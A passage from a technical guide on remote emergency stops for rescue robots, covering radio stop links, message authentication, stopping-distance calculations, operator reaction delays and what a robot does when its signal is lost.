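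The replacements had a radio as well as a cable, and a device that automatically wound in the cable to prevent tangles. *Remote Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power* (Asama, 2024) lists communication failure, operator error and radiation damage as direct causes of crews being unable to recover robots there, and also recommends combining wired and wireless links. Inside a building that blocks radio, the wireless link helps only if a relay or a second robot can get close enough.

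Losing Quince was expensive, but no casualty was beside it. In a collapsed building, a moving cable could catch on an injured person or pull down loose debris. A cable's large advantage for an emergency stop is that the robot can detect a cut almost immediately and halt. A cable is probably the most dependable stop link for a slow robot on a short route with few corners, but it is likely to snag or break over a long route through sharp rubble.

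### Athena's three radios

Athena's remote stop sends the same command over three kinds of radio at once. Fabian and colleagues built it for less than €90 in parts, using the same microcontroller board and long-range radio module in both the handheld transmitter and the receiver.

Two of the radio methods, Bluetooth Low Energy and ESP-NOW, are fast and work in both directions. ESP-NOW lets these boards exchange short messages without a Wi-Fi network. The transmitter sends the state of the stop over each of the two 20 times a second. The third method, LoRa, sends data slowly so that a receiver can recover a very weak signal. It carries messages only from the transmitter to the robot, about nine times a second. When the operator presses or releases the stop, the transmitter sends the change immediately. The robot needs only one of the three methods to get through, and it cuts motor power if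 it receives nothing over any of them for 300 milliseconds.

The range is about 20 metres with obstacles and over 70 metres without. Fabian and colleagues acknowledge that this is less than commercial systems offer. They tested the delay by switching the stop 1,000 times in each of five settings.

| Setting | Mean delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view, 12 metres | 8 ms | 29 ms |
| Behind a pillar, 3 metres | 8 ms | 113 ms |
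| Through a closed glass door, 12 metres | 8 ms | 62 ms |
| Through a stone wall, 12 metres | 33 ms | 128 ms |
| LoRa alone, clear view, 12 metres | 249 ms | 268 ms |

These are good results for such a cheap device. The stone wall made the delay longer and much less predictable, with a standard deviation of 29 milliseconds, but even the slowest command took about an eighth of a second. LoRa was much slower but very consistent.

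The delays were measured from the operator's command to release the stop until the power came back on. Fabian and colleagues timed the release rather than the stop because the voltage in their measuring circuit took time to drain away after a stop, and because the 300-millisecond timeout could have cut the power by itself. They argue that a stop command takes just as long to transmit as a release. That is reasonable for the radio, but they did not measure how quickly the power to the motors falls or how long the robot takes to halt.

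No test went beyond 12 metres, and one stone wall is a much weaker obstacle than a collapsed building. No test used LoRa alone through an obstacle either, although that is when the robot would depend on it. Bluetooth and ESP-NOW, the two fast radios, share the crowded 2.4 GHz band, so the same interference could block both. A crew should therefore plan for LoRa's quarter-second delay and expect 8 milliseconds only in good conditions.

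### Keeping strangers off the stop link

Anyone with a suitable transmitter can send radio messages to a robot, so the robot has to check which ones are genuine. DARPA cared about this because a stray stop command could ruin a team's scored run. All the teams' stop receivers used the same network number, but DARPA gave each team's receivers a different secret key for AES, a widely used encryption standard, so a robot would accept a stop only from a transmitter with the right key.

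Encryption hides a message's contents. To prevent forgery, the transmitter should also attach an authentication code calculated from the message and the secret key. The robot repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ. A stranger who doesn't know the key can't produce a matching code, but could still record a genuine message and play it back later. Each message therefore needs a higher number than the last, so that the robot can reject any message whose number it has already received.

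Playback is especially dangerous on a link with a heartbeat, because a false "carry on" heartbeat could keep the robot moving after the operator has pressed the button or lost contact. A false stop wastes time and may leave the robot blocking an exit. The robot should also stop when any of its radios receives a genuine stop signal, even if another radio is still receiving permission to move.

Encryption does not prevent jamming, in which someone drowns out the signal with noise. A jammer can halt a robot that stops when it loses its heartbeat signal. If the robot has no such timeout, the jammer can keep its operator from stopping it remotely, which is worse. The emergency responders who advised NIST wanted protection against both jamming and eavesdropping, and ICARUS's users required over-the-air security. Fabian and colleagues describe no encryption on Athena's stop link. That is understandable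 for short-range laboratory experiments, but the link would need encryption before the robot worked among casualties.

Secret keys create a risk at a large disaster, where crews from different organisations borrow one another's equipment. A spare transmitter with the wrong key looks normal but cannot stop the robot. Crews should load the keys beforehand and press every stop button once before the robot goes in. The button on the robot itself should not need a key.

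## Work out how far the robot travels before it stops

Even when the stop signal gets through, the robot doesn't stop immediately. Its stopping distance is how far it travels from the moment a danger arises, such as a casualty's arm slipping into its path, until it comes to a standstill. If that distance is longer than the gap to the person, the robot will hit them even if the operator does everything right.

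### The stopping-distance formula

Until the robot begins to brake, it carries on at its old speed. Over a total delay of *T* seconds at *v* metres per second, it covers *vT* metres. If it then loses speed at a steady rate of *a* metres per second every second, it needs *v*/*a* seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2, so it covers another *v*²/(2*a*) metres. The stopping distance *d* is therefore:

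*d* = *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Four delays make up *T*:

- Video delay is the time the picture takes to get from the robot's camera to the operator's screen.
- Reaction time is how long the operator takes to notice the danger, decide to stop the robot and press the button.
- Link delay is the time the command takes to reach the robot.
- Actuation delay is the time between the command's arrival and the start of braking.

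The braking rate depends on the ground as well as the robot. Loose dust reduces grip, and on a downhill slope gravity works against the brakes. A robot that brakes at 1.5 m/s² on level ground could not stop on a downhill slope steeper than about 9 degrees with the same braking force.

### Measured video delays

The best measurements come from remotely driven cars. In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) put a light in front of a parked car's camera and a light sensor on the operator's screen. They also fitted motion sensors to the car's and the operator's steering wheels to measure how long the car took to copy the operator's movement. They took more than 100 measurements on each of two public phone networks in Luxembourg.

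The median video delay was 202 milliseconds on 4G and 190 on 5G. Sending the picture across the 5G network took only about 15 milliseconds. Provost and colleagues attribute around 120 milliseconds to the camera, which they estimated by subtracting the other delays from the total. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), an earlier evaluation of the same car, also found an average delay of 202 milliseconds and judged it safe only below 20 km/h.

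Other machines have longer delays. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports a delay of about 300 milliseconds from vehicle to operator over a real wireless network. *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026) describes a remotely operated android with a video delay of 450 milliseconds. A network round trip took only about 40 milliseconds, so most of that delay must come from the equipment at either end.

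Half a second is a reasonable delay to assume for a rescue robot with a usable picture. The delay could be longer inside a collapsed building, where the radio may have to resend lost data.

### How quickly remote operators react

Hoffmann, Willert and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Influence of Image Quality on Operator Reaction Times*, showed 34 people recorded street scenes, compressed by different amounts, and asked them to brake when a ball rolled into the road. With the least compression, people took an average of 578 milliseconds to brake once the whole ball was visible. With the most compression, they took 939 milliseconds, and one person missed a ball.

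An operator can't count on being that fast. The participants weren't driving, they expected something to happen, and they already had a foot on the brake. A rescue operator may be steering with both hands and have to reach for the stop button. Allowing one second to notice a problem and press the button is therefore optimistic for anyone who isn't watching closely.

Compressing the video helps it get through a weak radio link, but the worst picture quality slowed Hoffmann's participants by about a third of a second. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel another half a metre in that time.

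Distraction adds a much longer delay. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers' reaction time* (2024) describes a study of a self-driving truck with a remote driver as backup. People who had been reading reacted an average of 5.3 seconds later when the truck needed help, and took 4.2 seconds longer to make important decisions. A supervisor who is looking at another robot's camera is probably more like these drivers than like someone with a foot on the brake. At 1.5 metres per second, a 5.3-second delay adds about 8 metres to the distance the robot travels before it stops.

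Unlike remotely driven cars on public roads, which have had safety drivers inside, a rescue robot has nobody on board who can step in. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyses 183 occasions in Las Vegas when a safety driver had to step in because of the remote driver's performance.

### The same idea in a factory

ISO 13855 is the international standard for how far safeguards such as light curtains should be from dangerous machinery. In a factory the machine usually stays in one place and the person moves, so the calculation uses the person's speed. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the current formula:

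*S* = *K* × *T* + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*

*S* is the minimum distance between the safeguard and the danger. *K* is the person's speed, which ISO sets at 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 for a moving arm. *T* is the time the machine takes to become safe after the safeguard detects someone. *D*<sub>DS</sub> allows for how far a hand or other body part can get past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts, and *Z* covers any further allowances. If a machine takes half a second to stop, a person can walk 0.8 metres in that time, so the light curtain has to be at least 0.8 metres from the danger, plus the allowances.

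This *T* includes no video delay or human reaction time, because the light curtain triggers the stop automatically. The factory calculation is therefore much more dependable than one for a remote operator. An engineer can measure how long a machine takes to stop, but a tired operator's reaction time may change from minute to minute.

The latest edition of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) adds a calculation for mobile machines, in which the required distance changes as they move. The standard still can't be applied unchanged to a disaster, because it leaves out people who run, jump or fall and covers only those aged 14 or over. Casualties may be children, and an injured person may well fall towards the robot.

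ISO defines "stopping distance" more narrowly than this section does, counting only from the moment something triggers the safety function, which for an emergency stop is the press of the button. A crew that finds a stopping distance in a robot's manual should check where the measurement starts. If it leaves out the video delay and the operator's reaction time, the crew should add the distance the robot travels during them.

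### A worked example

Suppose a robot is driving straight towards a casualty at 1.5 metres per second, Athena's top speed. The link delay below is close to what Fabian and colleagues measured for Athena's slowest radio. The other values are assumptions.

| Part of the stop | Value | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Video delay | 0.5 s (assumed) | 0.75 m |
| Noticing and pressing | 1.0 s (assumed) | 1.50 m |
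| Link delay | 0.25 s (rounded from Athena's measured delay) | 0.38 m |
| Actuation delay | 0 s (assumed) | 0 m |
| Braking | 1.5 m/s² (assumed) | 0.75 m |
| Total | | 3.4 m |

The robot travels about 3.4 metres before it stops, well over the 2-metre standoff distance in DARPA's Triage Challenge. Only the last 1.1 metres come after the button press. ISO's definition counts only that part, so a manual that used it would give about a third of the full distance.

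Assuming zero actuation delay is optimistic. Provost and colleagues estimated that their car's steering wheel moved about 270 milliseconds after the command reached the car. Brakes may respond faster than steering, but the same delay here would add another 0.4 metres to the stopping distance.

The example also assumes that the casualty stays still. The robot takes 2.75 seconds to stop, including the delays, and someone walking towards it at ISO's 1.6 metres per second would cover 4.4 metres in that time. The gap between them would shrink by almost 8 metres. Most people would stop walking, but a dazed casualty might not.

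To find the highest speed at which the robot can stop within a given distance, rearrange the formula:

*v* = √(*a*²*T*² + 2*ad*) − *aT*

With the same delays and braking, the robot can stop within 2 metres when travelling at 0.97 metres per second. This leaves no margin, so a sensible speed limit would be lower.

An extended arm leaves the robot much less room to stop. Athena's arm reaches 1.54 metres from the centre of the robot. If the software also measures the 2-metre gap from the centre, a fully extended arm leaves only 0.46 metres, and the highest speed falls to 0.25 metres per second. If the software measures from the front of the 0.7-metre body, the arm leaves 0.81 metres and the limit is about 0.43 metres per second.

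DARPA avoids this ambiguity by measuring from the nearest part of the robot to the nearest part of the casualty. Robot software should do the same and also allow for the arm's movement. An arm that swings forward while the robot is driving moves its gripper towards the person faster than the robot's base is moving.

### Which delay is worth reducing

The next table changes one thing at a time in the example.

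| Change | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 m |
| Cut link delay from 0.25 to 0.01 s | 3.0 m |
| Brake twice as hard, at 3 m/s² | 3.0 m |
| Cut video delay from 0.5 to 0.2 s | 2.9 m |
| Cut reaction time from 1.0 to 0.6 s | 2.8 m |
| Halve the speed, to 0.75 m/s | 1.5 m |

A faster radio is one of the least useful improvements. Even if the stop command arrived instantly, the robot would travel 3 metres. Provost and colleagues found much the same for their car, where the camera and steering accounted for nearly 400 of the 500 milliseconds of machine delay. Switching from 4G to 5G generally saved only 10 to 20 milliseconds. If the existing radio is reliable, a team with money for one improvement should probably buy a faster camera before a faster network.

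The operator's reaction is the largest delay in the example and the hardest to guarantee. A clear picture and a stop button under the operator's thumb both help, but neither would help much if a distraction delayed the operator by an extra 5.3 seconds. The robot would then travel more than 11 metres.

Halving the speed shortens the stopping distance more than any of the other changes because it reduces the distance covered during every delay, including the operator's, and cuts the braking distance to a quarter. The other four changes combined would bring the stopping distance down to 1.6 metres, and halving the speed alone would bring it slightly lower. Halving the speed also costs nothing to install and makes any collision less harmful.

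Driving more slowly makes the search take longer. A 50-metre corridor takes 33 seconds at 1.5 metres per second and 67 seconds at half that speed, and over a whole building the difference could matter to someone who is bleeding. It makes sense to drive quickly where the robot has a clear view and nobody is near, and slowly around corners, beside voids and close to casualties.

The robot's software should enforce the lower speed. It can measure the video and link delays continuously and use the formula to update the limit. If the total delay rose from 1.75 to 3 seconds, for example, the limit for a 2-metre gap would fall from 0.97 to 0.62 metres per second. The software can't easily measure the operator's attention, so it should use a cautious value for the reaction time.

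### How delay makes driving worse

Delay also makes a robot harder to steer, so the operator is more likely to need the emergency stop. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 10 people to drive a simulated robot along a route with a joystick, and delayed their commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. The participants' speed and accuracy fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Their brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, which suggests that they were working harder before the delay was long enough to make their driving worse.

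Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, tested larger delays of up to 900 milliseconds. Twenty drivers made a total of 700 runs, steering a simulated car through two lane changes marked by 30 cones. Lim and colleagues conclude that drivers kept control with delays of up to 300 milliseconds, but strayed further from the path and hit more cones with longer ones. The exact threshold is uncertain, because the path error differed significantly from driving without delay only at 500 milliseconds and above. At 900 milliseconds, the error was almost four times as large as at 300.

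Drivers responded to delay differently in the two experiments. Chen's participants slowed down as the delay grew to around 400 milliseconds, then slowed no further. Lim's drivers sped up at long delays, completing the course in an average of 6.6 seconds at 300 milliseconds but 3.4 seconds at 900. Lim and colleagues think the drivers began to put reaching the end ahead of avoiding the cones. This is a strong reason to have software limit the robot's speed, since some operators may go faster just when the robot needs a longer distance to stop.

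Both experiments used simulators, where a crash has no consequences, and neither involved rubble. The trend is still worrying for real machines, because the car tested by Provost and colleagues had a total delay of about 500 milliseconds on a working phone network, which is within the range that made driving worse in both simulators.

The deterioration is only partly due to people. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) describes simulations in which an automatic controller steered a car from delayed video. Its lane keeping also got worse, though not in proportion to the delay. Replacing the remote driver with software at the operator's end would therefore still leave part of the problem.

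Short delays can be harmless at low speed. In *Intuitive HRI Approach with Reliable and Resilient Wireless Communication for Rescue Robots*, Edlinger, Anschober and colleagues drove a real tracked rescue robot around four cones set a metre apart, using only its cameras. They drove the course under normal conditions, with an extra 100 milliseconds of delay, with 10% of the data missing, with a cap on the data rate, and with all three problems together. The robot completed 12 or 13 rounds in every three-minute run.

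That is encouraging, but the test conditions were mild. The extra delay was below the level at which Chen and Lim saw driving get worse, and the cap was higher than the robot's normal data rate, so it restricted little. Each condition was also run only once.

*Teleoperated control of locomotion with time delays for reconnaissance*, a University of Twente student thesis on exploring fires by robot, found that operators mostly maintained their performance when the video was delayed but became much more frustrated. Frustration matters on a search that lasts hours, even if it barely affects results in a short experiment. The thesis recommends driving slowly, which would also shorten the stopping distance.

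### What DARPA's 30-second limit protects

DARPA allows 30 seconds for the team's wireless stop. A robot that kept moving at 1.5 metres per second for all of that time would travel 45 metres. To stay within the 2-metre standoff distance during a 30-second stop, it would have to move at less than 7 centimetres per second.

A much shorter limit would not solve the problem, because it applies only after someone triggers the stop. In the worked example, the robot travels 2.25 metres during the video delay and the operator's reaction. By then it has already crossed the standoff distance, so even an instant stop would come too late. The operator has to press the button before the robot gets that close, or drive more slowly.

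The limit mainly protects people who are not yet near the robot. It prevents a faulty robot from wandering around the course indefinitely, and it means recovery staff know how long they may have to wait before approaching. DARPA also requires a clear visual signal, such as a red light, that the robot has halted, so staff don't have to guess from a distance. A generous limit probably also makes it easier for different kinds of robots to compete, including legged ones that need time to reach a stable position.

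A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second could travel another 7.5 metres even in the 5 seconds allowed for the button on the robot. That delay is acceptable for securing a robot that is already stationary, but far too long if its track is about to run over someone's leg.

DARPA's standoff distance for ground robots doesn't depend on their speed either. It is 2 metres for all of them, even at the speed limit of 5 metres per second, when a robot with the delays and braking in the example would need 17 metres to stop. For drones, the distance rises with weight, from 1 metre for those under 175 grams to 10 metres for those over 5 kilograms.

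A rescue team should therefore set its own limit as a distance, and test it at the robot's working speed on similar ground. At 0.5 metres per second, for example, the robot would travel 0.75 metres during the video delay and the operator's reaction. If the casualty was 2 metres away at the start, the robot would have to stop within 1.25 metres of the button press, less any margin the team wants to keep between them.

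## Decide what the robot does when the signal is lost

A robot that halts whenever it loses its signal can search only as far as the radio reaches. Letting it carry on extends the search, but nobody can stop it from a distance until it comes back into range.

### Stop when the messages cease

Athena's remote stop puts control before reach:

1. The operator's transmitter keeps sending the state of the stop over all three of its radios.
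2. While the messages arrive and permit movement, the receiver on the robot keeps the motors on.
3. If 300 milliseconds pass without a message on any radio, the receiver acts as if the operator had pressed the stop, and the motors lose power.

The robot can move only while it keeps receiving the transmitter's signal. A flat transmitter battery or a broken antenna stops it just as pressing the button would, so most faults are noticed because the robot halts.

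Fabian and colleagues built this design to make experiments safer, and it suits that purpose because the people at risk are close by and restarting the robot takes a few seconds. In a collapsed building, it would confine Athena to the roughly 20 metres that its stop radio covers through obstacles, and it could halt the robot on a staircase or on top of a casualty.

Stopping when the signal is lost can work even for a robot that has to balance. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, engineers broke the link to a humanoid in four ways, including switching off the wireless access point and disconnecting an antenna, and tested each way three times. The robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still have about a 28% chance of passing all twelve tests.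 The engineers left the rate of false stops to a later study.

A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is still running. MAVSDK's *Heartbeat Watchdog*, a page of documentation for drone-control software, warns that in one arrangement the watchdog (a timer that acts if nothing resets it) tracks only the program that resets it. If a background program sends the heartbeat, the operator's screen and stop button could freeze while the robot keeps receiving the signal that allows it to move. The circuit that reads the stop button should therefore send the heartbeat.

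Spot checks that the operator's device is still responding by sending it a number, which the device has to return with every binary digit flipped. A wrong answer does not reset the timer. According to Boston Dynamics, however, programmers choose the timeout, which can be as long as 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours, for the most closely checked device. A heartbeat with a timeout that long would not protect anyone near the robot.

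### Stop only on command

The receiver that DARPA supplied for its underground contest works the other way round:

1. When the receiver powers up, its output is in the "run" state.
2. DARPA's transmitters stay silent until staff need them, which avoids interference with the teams' own radios.
3. When staff switch a transmitter on, it broadcasts a stop message 5 to 30 times a second. Receivers that pick up the message can pass it on to other robots.
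4. The receiver's output changes to "stop", and the robot halts.

A robot that is out of range receives no stop command, so it keeps going. This suited the recovery crews for whom DARPA designed the system, because a robot close enough to endanger them was probably also close enough to receive the command from their transmitters. If the robots had needed a heartbeat signal from the entrance to keep moving, every robot that explored beyond radio contact would have stopped. DARPA kept the same receiver for the Triage Challenge in 2024.

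Repeating the command lets this design work over a patchy link. If each message has an independent 50% chance of being lost and the transmitter sends five a second, the chance of losing all of the first ten is 1 in 1,024, so the command almost always arrives within two seconds. But repetition doesn't help if the link is dead, and staff may not find out that it is dead until they try to use it.

*Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes an accident in England in July 2019, during a demonstration flight by a 95-kilogram drone in front of about 200 guests. Just over a minute after take-off, the pilot lost control. A colleague tried the kill switch, but it had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet (2,400 metres), into airspace where aircraft wait to land at Gatwick Airport. When its battery ran out, it fell into a field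 40 metres from occupied houses. Nobody was hurt.

The kill switch had its own battery and radio, and the crew had tested it successfully before the flight. But it cut the power only if it received a command, and its radio link was one-way, so the crew could not tell whether the link was still working. The AAIB also found poor workmanship, including loose jumper wires. If any one of them had failed, the switch could have stopped working.

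A switch that cut the power whenever it lost its signal would probably have brought the drone down near the runway. It would also have crashed the drone after any brief radio fault. A false stop is much less harmful for a tracked robot on level ground, which is a good reason to prefer that such robots stop when they lose the signal near people.

A robot that keeps working without a signal should still exchange heartbeat messages with the operator's transmitter while it is in range. The transmitter can then show which robots the stop button can reach and warn the operator before one goes out of range.

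### Robots that keep following their last command

A robot can also carry on because nobody decided what it should do. When the Airspeeder drone lost its signal, its control system levelled the aircraft and held the last throttle setting, so if it was climbing, it would keep climbing.

Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024), in *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces*, report the same fault in two robotic rubbish bins on wheels that they put on public squares in New York. Hidden researchers steered the robots with game controllers over Wi-Fi. The operator had to hold down a button to make a robot move, and releasing the button stopped the robot.

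In early tests, a robot could leave radio range just before the stop command arrived. The circuit board that drove its motors then kept executing the last command it had received. Releasing the button made no difference, because the command this sent could not reach the robot either. Bu and colleagues point out that no software at the operator's end can fix this.

They solved this with a watchdog timer on the motor board itself. Every command resets the timer, so the operator's system has to keep sending commands even when the robot is standing still. If none arrives for one second, the board shuts down the motors, whatever the last command was. At 1.5 metres per second, a robot would travel 1.5 metres in that time.

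Putting the watchdog on the motor board also protects against failures inside the robot. If the main computer crashes, the radio may still receive heartbeats normally while the motors follow an old command. *ZeloS* (2025) describes a research vehicle for automated driving in which a central watchdog stops all the drive units if one of them reports a fault or an important message is late. Each drive unit also stops itself if commands from the main computer stop arriving. If that system fails, a separate wireless emergency stop can remove the motors' turning force.

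An autonomous robot needs a watchdog on its motor board too, but that watchdog can't replace the heartbeat from the operator. The robot's own computer sends the motor commands, and it will keep sending them after the robot leaves radio range.

When a link recovers, the robot may also act one by one on commands that queued up during the delay, even though the scene has changed. Bu and colleagues suggest discarding old commands in favour of new ones. A stop command is the exception, because it has to latch.

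### How often a short timeout stops the robot by mistake

Radio links lose messages even when they are working, so a robot that stops on silence will sometimes stop for no good reason. Suppose one radio sends *f* messages a second, each message has a probability *p* of being lost, and the robot stops after *k* losses in a row. If the losses are independent, the average time *t* before a false stop is:

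*t* = (1 − *p*<sup>*k*</sup>) / (*f* (1 − *p*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup>)

About *f*(1 − *p*) messages get through each second, and each has a probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup> of being followed by *k* losses. The product of the two is the approximate number of false stops per second, and its reciprocal is the time between them. The remaining factor, 1 − *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, excludes the time the robot spends waiting for the next message after a stop, and matters only when losses are heavy.

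The table applies the formula to a radio that sends 20 messages a second. The last column shows how far a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel after the last message before stopping, if it braked at 1.5 m/s² once the timeout expired.

| Timeout | Losses in a row | False stop at 10% loss | At 30% loss | At 50% loss | Travel without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 6 | Every 15 hours | Every 98 seconds | Every 6 seconds | 1.2 m |
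| 0.5 s | 10 | Every 18 years | Every 3.4 hours | Every 102 seconds | 1.5 m |
| 1 s | 20 | Practically never | Every 65 years | Every 29 hours | 2.25 m |

With a 0.3-second timeout, the robot is almost unaffected by 10% loss and close to useless at 50%. At 30%, it would stop about every 98 seconds of driving. If the operator then took 30 seconds to check the cameras and reset it, the robot would spend nearly a quarter of the search standing still. Operators who have to keep resetting the robot all day are likely to try to disable the timeout.

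False stops are also dangerous for a robot that may fall when it halts. The humanoid software stopped the robot upright in 96.4% of simulated trials. At that success rate, a robot that had to stop every 98 seconds would fall about once every 45 minutes.

A longer timeout greatly reduces false stops, but the robot travels further without control. If the link fails just as the operator presses the button, the robot doesn't start to brake until the timeout expires. With the half-second video delay and one-second reaction assumed in the worked example, the total stopping distance would be about 3.5 metres for a 0.3-second timeout and 4.5 metres for a one-second timeout, and the extra metre could be enough for the robot to hit a casualty.

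A second radio helps if it loses messages independently of the first. If Athena's two fast radios each lost 30% of their messages this way, both would lose the same message 9% of the time. A false stop would then come about every 29 hours, even without LoRa, the slow third radio. But interference or a wall is likely to affect both fast radios at once.

LoRa can get through on a much weaker signal, but it sends only nine messages a second, so only two are due within each 300-millisecond timeout. If LoRa is the only radio still working, losing two messages in a row will stop the robot. At 10% loss, the formula gives a false stop every 12 seconds. So Athena would gain little from LoRa's longer reach unless it had a longer timeout and a lower speed limit whenever LoRa was its only link.

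### Why losses come in bursts

The formula assumes that messages are lost independently of each other. In a building, a message is more likely to be lost if the previous one was, because both losses usually have the same cause. *RCAMP* (Caccamo, Parasuraman and colleagues, 2017), a study of how robots can avoid or recover from lost contact, uses a standard model with three causes of signal loss: distance, obstacles and reflections. A concrete wall blocks the signal for as long as the robot is behind it. Reflections create small spots where the signal is weak, and it stays weak if the robot halts in one.

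The average loss rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the robot will stop. Suppose a link loses 10% of its messages because it goes silent for one second in every ten. A robot with a 0.3-second timeout would stop every ten seconds, although the formula predicts a false stop every 15 hours. Bursts can also make the formula overestimate the number of stops. A link that works perfectly for half an hour and then fails for half an hour has a 50% loss rate, but stops the robot only once.

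Teams should therefore drive the robot through realistic rubble at working speed, record the length of every gap between messages, and choose the timeout from those records. Driving slowly can make each gap longer because the robot takes longer to pass through weak spots caused by reflections. At 2.4 GHz, these spots are typically about 6 centimetres apart, a distance the robot covers in 0.04 seconds at 1.5 metres per second but 0.6 seconds at 0.1 metres per second. The robot should still drive slowly near people.

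Bursts also make it harder to restart the robot. A robot that stops because it has entered a weak spot may be unable to receive the reset. Moving it back a few centimetres might restore contact, but someone has to decide beforehand whether the robot may do that by itself.

### Slow down before stopping

A robot can begin to slow down as soon as its messages are late, and stop only if the silence continues. Suppose a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second brakes to 0.5 metres per second after 0.3 seconds of silence, then begins braking to a stop once the silence has lasted 2 seconds. At the braking rate used in the table, it would travel about 1.7 metres before stopping. If it stayed at full speed for those 2 seconds, it would travel 3.75 metres.

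Slowing down when the signal is lost allows a timeout long enough to cover short gaps, without letting the robot travel as far as it would at full speed with a one-second timeout. Unlike a full stop, it needs no reset, so the robot can speed up again when the messages return. It is probably the best first response for most ground robots, but a robot already close to a casualty should stop as soon as the normal timeout expires.

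Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* lets programmers set up a series of responses like this for Spot. In its example, the robot records the loss of contact after 10 seconds, starts to return after 15, shuts off its motors after 25 and switches itself off after 60.

Those times are only an example and would be far too long near people. Under that policy alone, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second could travel 22.5 metres before it responded. It would then have only 10 seconds to regain contact before its motors shut off.

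Programmers can also tie a policy to the program controlling Spot, and Spot deletes that policy when another program takes over. A crew that hands the robot to another operator should check that the new operator's policy is in place before the robot moves.

### Go back to regain contact

A robot that has driven out of range can often regain contact by going back the way it came. Team CoSTAR's robots did this in a limestone mine, where Agha and colleagues report that a wheeled robot retraced its route after more than 10 minutes out of range of the base station. Even at 0.5 metres per second, a robot could travel 300 metres in that time.

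The same team's robots also recorded the signal strength at points along their routes. When a robot had built up too much unsent data, it headed for the nearest point where the signal had been more than 100 times as strong as the noise. If the data was still not getting through after 60 seconds, it tried a point closer to the base. These rules were meant for delivering search results, but they would also bring a robot back within range of its stop button. For that purpose, the robot should turn back within seconds of losing the signal, rather than minutes.

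Caccamo and colleagues wanted the robot to regain its signal without driving all the way back. Their software maps signal strength as the robot moves, predicts where the signal will be strong, and plans a route there over ground the robot can cross. In simulations of a damaged site, it restored contact after a robot left radio range, and it found a new route when one of two access points failed. The software needs measurements from about 5 metres of driving before it can predict signal strength, and the team had not yet tested it on a real robot.

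Going back has two dangers that matter more for an emergency stop than for collecting data. First, the operator may have pressed the stop button just after the link failed. The robot can't tell this from an ordinary loss of signal, so it may start moving when the operator has ordered it to stay still. Second, the robot will be driving towards the entrance, and rescuers may have followed it in, so a passage that was empty earlier may now have a medic kneeling in it.

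A robot should go back by itself only if the operator allowed it before the search, and only slowly enough for its own sensors to protect anyone in its path. Otherwise, it is safer to leave the robot where it is and move the radio. Caccamo and colleagues mention that when their project helped Italian firefighters after the Amatrice earthquake, access points had to be moved regularly so that the robot could reconnect. Moving the radio takes longer and may put a rescuer at risk, but the robot doesn't have to move near people without an operator in control.

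### Drones that lose contact

A drone that loses contact usually flies back to its launch point. This often works well outdoors, where the drone can climb above obstacles and navigate by satellite. Inside a building, the ceiling limits how high it can climb, and there may be no satellite signal. DARPA's 2026 advice to land in place indoors avoids the return flight, which the rules call hazardous. But a drone that has landed on the course may not take off again during that run.

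Landing in place is a sensible choice for a small indoor drone because it quickly ends the danger from the propellers, and the drone doesn't have to find its way out through doorways without help. The main danger is that it lands on a casualty. DARPA reduces this risk by forbidding drones to hover in a cone directly above a casualty, so a drone that obeys the rule should already be to one side when it starts to descend. It should still check the floor with its sensors, because a person may have moved beneath it.

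A drone that works both indoors and outdoors needs a different response to signal loss for each. The pilot should select the indoor setting before flying the drone through a window or door, because the signal may fail as soon as the drone is inside.

### Carry on within limits

Some searches are worthwhile only if the robot can work out of contact. The operator can still limit how far it goes, how long it stays away or what it does.

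A limit on area is the easiest limit to relate to people's safety. If rescuers have checked that a corridor is empty and closed it off, a robot can search it without a stop link at little risk to anyone. DARPA requires teams in the Triage Challenge to use satellite coordinates to set up a geofence, a boundary that a robot's software must not let it cross. Underground, the robot would have to use its own map instead. Errors in its estimated position build up as it travels, so the boundary needs a wide margin.

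A time limit is simpler and doesn't depend on a map. A robot allowed 60 seconds without contact at 0.5 metres per second can travel at most 30 metres. The limit should include the return journey, so the robot would have to turn round after 30 seconds, or 15 metres. But a timer doesn't protect anyone within those 15 metres, so it works best as a second limit on a robot that already has a boundary.

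A robot can also finish the task it has started and then wait. *Underground Multi-robot Systems at Work* (2025) describes a test in which one mining robot picked up a second, put it in place and signalled it to begin. The Wi-Fi then cut out. The second robot finished positioning its legs and waited for the network to return before reporting that it was done. That is reasonable in a mine with nobody nearby, but a robot moving an arm or shifting rubble near a casualty shouldn't continue just because the task has a definite end.

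If an operator presses the stop button while the robot is out of contact, the command should take effect when contact returns. The transmitter and every relay should keep repeating it until the robot confirms that it has stopped. A robot on its way back will then halt as soon as it comes into range, before it reaches the people near the entrance.

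## Build in stops that need no human

When the operator is too slow or out of contact, only devices on the robot can prevent a collision or make it less harmful. These devices limit the robot's speed and force, stop it when someone is too close, and keep it inside set boundaries.

### Deaths beside remote-controlled mining machines

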